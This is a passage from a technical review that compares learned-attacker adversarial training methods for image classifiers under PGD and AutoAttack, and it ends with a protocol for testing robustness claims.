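| MNIST, small network | PGD adversarial training | 99.17% | 94.89% | 94.28% | 98.38% | 95.83% | 94.28% |
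| MNIST, small network | L2L-DA | 98.76% | 94.73% | 93.22% | 97.69% | 95.28% | 93.16% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | PGD adversarial training | 81.11% | 42.32% | 40.75% | 42.26% | 43.55% | 40.75% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | L2L-DA | 77.47% | 35.49% | 34.27% | 35.31% | 36.27% | 34.27% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | PGD adversarial training | 86.28% | 46.64% | 45.13% | 46.64% | 48.46% | 45.13% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | L2L-DA | 85.30% | 45.47% | 44.35% | 44.19% | 47.16% | 44.19% |

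L2L-DA was less robust than PGD training on all three networks, by about one point on two of them and 6.5 points on VGG-16. A likely reason is that its generator was a weaker attack than plain PGD. Ten steps of the generator left accuracy higher than ten steps of PGD did in every comparison, including those on classifiers trained with L2L-DA.

Xiong and Hsieh were testing a competitor to their own method, and settings recommended for one network may not suit VGG-16, where the gap was largest. Their transfer attacks revealed no additional weakness. On adversarial examples generated with a separate PGD-trained VGG-16, L2L-DA kept 60.32% accuracy and PGD training 62.57%, but L2L-DA started from a lower clean accuracy and lost slightly less. Still, neither group's results show an advantage for L2L-DA over PGD training.

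### L2L with adversarial interpolation

The highest robust accuracy reported for any learned attacker on CIFAR-10 comes from a combination of L2L with adversarial interpolation training, a method that changes labels as well as images. For each training image, interpolation training picks a second image at random. It then perturbs the first image according to how similar the two images' internal features are, and softens the label:

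$$\tilde{y}_i = (1-\epsilon_y)\,y_i + \epsilon_y\,\frac{1-y_j}{C-1}$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the labels, each written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and C is the number of classes. Jiang and colleagues set $\epsilon_y$ to 0.5. With ten classes and two images from different classes, the classifier should give a probability of about 0.56 to the correct class, 0 to the second image's class, and about 0.06 to each of the other eight.

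The original method makes the perturbation with a single gradient step. Jiang and colleagues replaced this step with their gradient attacker, which receives the gradient of the feature similarity instead of the gradient of the loss. Both classifiers in the table are WideResNet-34-10.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Interpolation training | Interpolation training with L2L |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 90.43% | 91.65% |
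| PGD-20 | 75.33% | 80.87% |
| PGD-100 | 67.84% | 79.20% |
| CW, 20 steps | 64.79% | 74.88% |
| CW, 100 steps | 61.69% | 73.46% |

The left-hand column was already misleading. Under AutoAttack, the published interpolation-trained classifier kept only 36.45% accuracy, below the 44.04% of the PGD-trained one. Croce and Hein's results for the separate attacks show where the apparent robustness came from. Their automatic version of PGD left 71.40% accuracy when it maximized cross-entropy. With a loss based on score differences it left 49.40%, and when it aimed at nine wrong classes in turn it left 37.54%. The targeted loss is

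$$-\,\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, $z_t$ that of the target class, and $z_{(k)}$ the k-th highest score. The numerator shrinks only as the target class catches up with the correct class. Cross-entropy can rise without any wrong class overtaking the correct one, and training on softened labels may encourage that outcome.

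Increasing the step size of PGD on cross-entropy from a quarter of the budget to twice the budget lowered accuracy from 71.42% to 62.52%. Steps of twice the budget move most pixels from one edge of the budget to the other. Croce and Hein compare such large steps to an informed random search, and suggest that classifiers vulnerable to it have a loss surface unsuited to ordinary gradient attacks.

These results cast doubt on the combined figure of 79.20%, because Jiang and colleagues obtained it with the same kinds of attack that had overestimated the robustness of interpolation training, and they did not report a targeted attack. Even their lowest figure, 73.46%, is about 14 points higher than the figure for the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier that Croce and Hein tested in the same year, even though that classifier was trained on additional images. Masked gradients are a more likely explanation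 than an advance of that size.

But the combined classifier could lose less than 32 points, because it has a different network and its perturbations come from a trained attacker instead of one gradient step. Running a targeted attack on the classifier itself would show how much it loses, but nobody seems to have published one.

A similar concern applies to Baytaş and Deb's method, whose attacker maximizes a transport distance between features. Feature scattering is a hand-designed method that uses the same kind of distance. Its robust accuracy fell from a reported 60.6% to 36.64% under AutoAttack. Baytaş and Deb's results under the CW attack also suggest a similar weakness in their method.

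### LAS-AT and A²

The LAS-AT and A² papers report their own AutoAttack evaluations. The table gives results for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and the gain each paper reports under PGD-20. MART is a training method that puts more weight on misclassified examples.

| Training method | Learned attacker | AutoAttack without it | AutoAttack with it | Gain | Gain under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
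| PGD adversarial training | LAS-AT | 51.69% | 53.58% | 1.89 | 1.41 |
| TRADES | LAS-AT | 53.40% | 54.15% | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| AWP | LAS-AT | 53.90% | 55.52% | 1.62 | 2.03 |
| PGD adversarial training | A² | 47.04% | 48.36% | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| TRADES | A² | 53.08% | 55.03% | 1.95 | 3.51 |
| MART | A² | 51.10% | 52.38% | 1.28 | 1.69 |
| AWP | A² | 54.04% | 54.86% | 0.82 | 1.36 |

All seven gains remain under AutoAttack, which is good evidence that they are not just resistance to PGD. A²'s gains are smaller than under PGD-20 by a quarter to almost a half, so part of its improvement under PGD-20 was specific to that attack. LAS-AT keeps more of its gains, and one of them grows.

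LAS-AT also has the broadest evidence. On CIFAR-100, Jia and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracy gains of 1.2 points over PGD training, 2.2 over TRADES and 1.9 over AWP. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet, the gains over the same three methods were 3.0, 1.8 and 1.1 points. All nine comparisons showed gains, which is hard to put down to chance, although some gains are small. An accuracy near 50% on 10,000 test images has a sampling error of about half a point, before counting variation between training runs.

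Under AutoAttack, LAS-AT reached 49.06% on ResNet-18 with only the current-attack term in its score and 49.89% with all three terms. The other two terms added 0.83 points, about twice what they added under ten-step PGD.

### FGSM-SDI

FGSM-SDI has AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both for the checkpoint that did best under ten-step PGD and for the end of training.

| Training attack | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
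|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 37.07% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-SDI, generator reads image only | 36.72% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-SDI, generator reads gradient only | 44.26% | 44.26% |
| FGSM-SDI, generator reads both | 48.50% | 47.91% |
| PGD, two steps | 44.47% | 44.14% |
| PGD, four steps | 45.11% | 44.60% |
| PGD, ten steps | 48.68% | 48.93% |

The results support the main claim. FGSM-SDI beats two-step PGD training by about four points and comes within about a point of ten-step PGD training. At the last checkpoint, it trails ten-step PGD training by half a point under the PGD-20 attack and by one point under AutoAttack.

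A generator given only the gradient is no better than two-step PGD, which uses the same number of gradients. A generator given only the image doesn't beat a random start, even at its best checkpoint. Only the generator given both the image and the gradient outperforms two-step PGD, so the image helps, but not without the gradient.

### Methods without a result

No AutoAttack result seems to be available for several of the main methods:

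- L2L, with or without interpolation
- RNN-Adv and RNN-TRADES, the two versions of Xiong and Hsieh's recurrent optimizer
- adversarial distributional training
- the attackers from 2017 to 2019 of Lee and colleagues, Hamm and Mehra, and Wang and Yu, which predate AutoAttack.

Subtracting a typical drop from the PGD results is not a safe way to estimate the missing figures, because the drop varies too much between training methods. In Jia and colleagues' LAS-AT experiments, the baselines all use WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, but their drops in accuracy from PGD-20 to AutoAttack range from 2.4 to 19.2 points. GAIRAT, which reweights training examples, had the largest drop. Its PGD-20 accuracy was the highest of all the baselines, at 59.54%, and its AutoAttack accuracy was the lowest, at 40.30%. MART's accuracy was 3.5 points higher than that of PGD training under PGD-20 but 0.6 points lower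 under AutoAttack.

L2L's CW results don't fill the gap either, because the CW attack in those tests was weak. On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues' PGD-trained baseline had higher accuracy under CW (25.95%) than under PGD-100 (22.06%). In the LAS-AT experiments, by contrast, CW was stronger than 50-step PGD on all but one classifier. L2L's 57.07% accuracy under CW on CIFAR-10 is therefore probably too high an estimate of its robustness.

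The recurrent optimizer's least reliable results are those on MNIST, because none of the attacks used to test it there was a black-box search. AutoAttack lowered the published TRADES classifier's robust accuracy on MNIST by 2.8 points, to about 92.8%. Xiong and Hsieh report a gain of only 0.3 points over TRADES on that dataset, which a stronger test could easily erase or reverse.

### A learned optimizer as a test

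Yang and colleagues used a learned optimizer to test classifiers that were already trained, not to train them. Their Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA) works much like Xiong and Hsieh's optimizer. At step $t$, a small recurrent network turns the gradient $\nabla_t$ into a direction $g_t$, and the attack adds a fixed multiple of $g_t$ to the image.

They made two changes to the way the network learns. The projection blocks the gradient for any pixel that has left the budget, so they treat the projection as if it did nothing when they backpropagate. They also keep the output close to PGD's own step, by maximizing

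$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x^t),y\big) - \lambda\,\big\|g_t-\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_t)\big\|_2^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

The network starts from a rule known to work and departs from it only where doing so raises the loss. In one comparison, training with this penalty was faster and produced a stronger attack than training without it.

An optimizer trained against one classifier may not work on others. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues used four classifiers and split them at random in every iteration, three for training and one for checking. They took a trial step on the three, and maximized the objective on the three plus the objective that the stepped parameters reached on the fourth:

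$$\max_\phi\; J_{3}(\phi) + J_{1}\big(\phi+\beta\nabla_\phi J_{3}(\phi)\big)$$

The update therefore favours changes that also help against a classifier the trial step did not use.

MAMA reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all 12 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers tested, including the four used in its training. It used about 2,000 forward passes per image, compared with 7,400 for AutoAttack. The differences in accuracy were tiny, from 0.03 to 0.40 percentage points, or 3 to 40 test images. Without further training, the same optimizer also matched or slightly beat AutoAttack on three CIFAR-100 and two ImageNet classifiers.

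Little of MAMA's advantage over AutoAttack came from the learned rule. MAMA begins each search from starting points chosen to vary the classifier's outputs. A hand-designed attack with the same kind of starting points and the same number of steps came within 0.05 to 0.18 points of MAMA on every classifier. On the classifier where MAMA beat AutoAttack by 0.40 points, the hand-designed attack beat AutoAttack by 0.28.

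MAMA is useful mainly as a test that needs less computation. Its results also suggest that on classifiers trained with hand-designed attacks, a better search finds very few additional adversarial examples, which limits what a learned attacker can add to training. None of the 12 classifiers was trained with a learned attacker, so the results can't show whether such classifiers have adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses and a learned optimizer would find.

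### Were the baselines fair?

The 1.32-point AutoAttack gain that Xu and colleagues report for A² over a PGD-trained baseline is unreliable, because the baseline's accuracy of 47.04% is probably not an AutoAttack result. Croce and Hein list the same figure as the reported accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, and measured 44.04% in their own test. Jiang and colleagues copied 47.04% as their baseline's accuracy under PGD-20. Xu and colleagues' TRADES baseline of 53.08% may also be a copy, since it equals Croce and Hein's AutoAttack figure for the published TRADES classifier. If so, the TRADES comparison is between two training setups as well as two attacks.

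Early stopping, which avoids robust overfitting by keeping an earlier checkpoint, affects comparisons more than copying baseline results from other papers does. Jia and colleagues' baseline for LAS-AT used early stopping and reached 51.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Mądry and colleagues' classifier, with the same architecture, reached 44.04%. Both classifiers were trained against PGD, though other settings differed. The 7.7-point difference is about four times the largest gain that LAS-AT or A² achieved under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

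Several learned attackers look less impressive beside this stronger baseline:

| Training method, WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training, early stopping | 55.08% | 51.69% |
| L2L, image and gradient | 51.17% | not given |
| L2L, two steps | 54.32% | not given |
| A² with PGD adversarial training's loss | 54.68% | 48.36% |
| LAS-AT with PGD adversarial training's loss | 56.49% | 53.58% |

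Only LAS-AT is ahead of PGD training. The comparison is rough because the results come from different codebases and L2L's test budget of 0.031 was slightly smaller than 8/255, which favours L2L a little. It still shows that the published leads of L2L and A² over PGD training depended on weak baselines. It doesn't show that either method makes training worse, since either might also have gained from early stopping.

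A difference in network size can hide the gain from a learned attacker. LAS-AT combined with AWP reached 55.52% robust accuracy on WideResNet-34-10 and 57.61% on the much larger WideResNet-70-16. The larger network added 2.1 points, more than the strategy network added to AWP.

LAS-AT has the fairest comparisons of the group because Jia and colleagues trained their versions with the same settings as the baselines. The main doubt is whether its gains come from larger training budgets, which a hand-written schedule might also provide.

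### What the most robust classifiers use

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 all used variations of PGD adversarial training, and the best of them also trained on additional images. One of these best classifiers, a WideResNet-28-10, reached 59.53% robust accuracy.

LAS-AT was briefly among the most robust classifiers trained without extra data. Its 57.61% accuracy under AutoAttack with WideResNet-70-16 slightly exceeded the 57.20% of the leading entry on AutoAttack's public leaderboard, which had the same architecture. The 0.4-point lead can't be credited to the strategy network alone because the classifier also used AWP. LAS-AT still uses PGD to compute the perturbation, and no classifier trained on perturbations generated directly by a network has a comparable AutoAttack result.

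Extra data improved robustness more than any learned attacker did. The 2020 classifier was more robust than LAS-AT's and used a much smaller network. By 2024, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers had passed 70% accuracy under AutoAttack, mainly because they used larger networks trained on millions of synthetic images. PGD was still the usual inner attack.

### A test protocol

Testing a classifier trained with a learned attacker requires strong attacks and a baseline. The baseline should use PGD training with the same network, data and number of epochs, and the developer should choose both checkpoints on separate validation images. If the expected gain is only a point or two, each method needs several runs. The following tests then apply to both classifiers.

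1. Run the standard version of AutoAttack on the full test set and record the result of each of its four attacks. If Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks by several points, as it did on L2L-DA's MNIST classifier, suspect masked gradients.

2. Adapt an attack to the defense. Aim at every wrong class in turn, try step sizes from a tenth of the budget to twice the budget, and add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. If training used an unusual objective, such as a distance between features, maximize that too. AutoAttack's fixed settings can be too weak. On a classifier with a discontinuous output, Square Attack left 20.44% accuracy with 5,000 queries. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts it left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

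3. Freeze the classifier and train a new attacker against it from random weights. Use the architecture from training and at least one other, including one that reads the gradient. Train on training images until the loss levels off, and measure accuracy on test images. If the new attacker does much better than the old one, the classifier had adapted to its opponent. Wang and Yu's classifier did poorly in such a test, and Hamm and Mehra's cross-tests show why the new attacker can't be the only test.

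4. Make adversarial examples on other networks and transfer them. Good sources are an undefended network, a PGD-trained one, and a second copy of the defended classifier trained from a different seed. These examples should do less damage than white-box attacks. With the slim version of L2L's gradient attacker, the classifier kept 69.95% accuracy on PGD examples from a PGD-trained network, well above its 53.02% under a direct PGD attack. Jiang and colleagues caution that transfer attacks vary a lot in strength, so a good result here is weak evidence.

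5. Raise the test budget in stages. Accuracy should keep falling and eventually reach zero, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image altogether. Jiang and colleagues ran this check on CIFAR-100 with ten-step PGD, scaling the step size with the budget, and the attack did reach complete success. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is failing and the results at the normal budget are unreliable.

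At the normal budget, an image counts as robust in the final figure only if the classifier gets it right under every attack in the first four tests. A classifier trained with a learned attacker has to beat the PGD baseline on that figure, because a lead under one attack can disappear under another.
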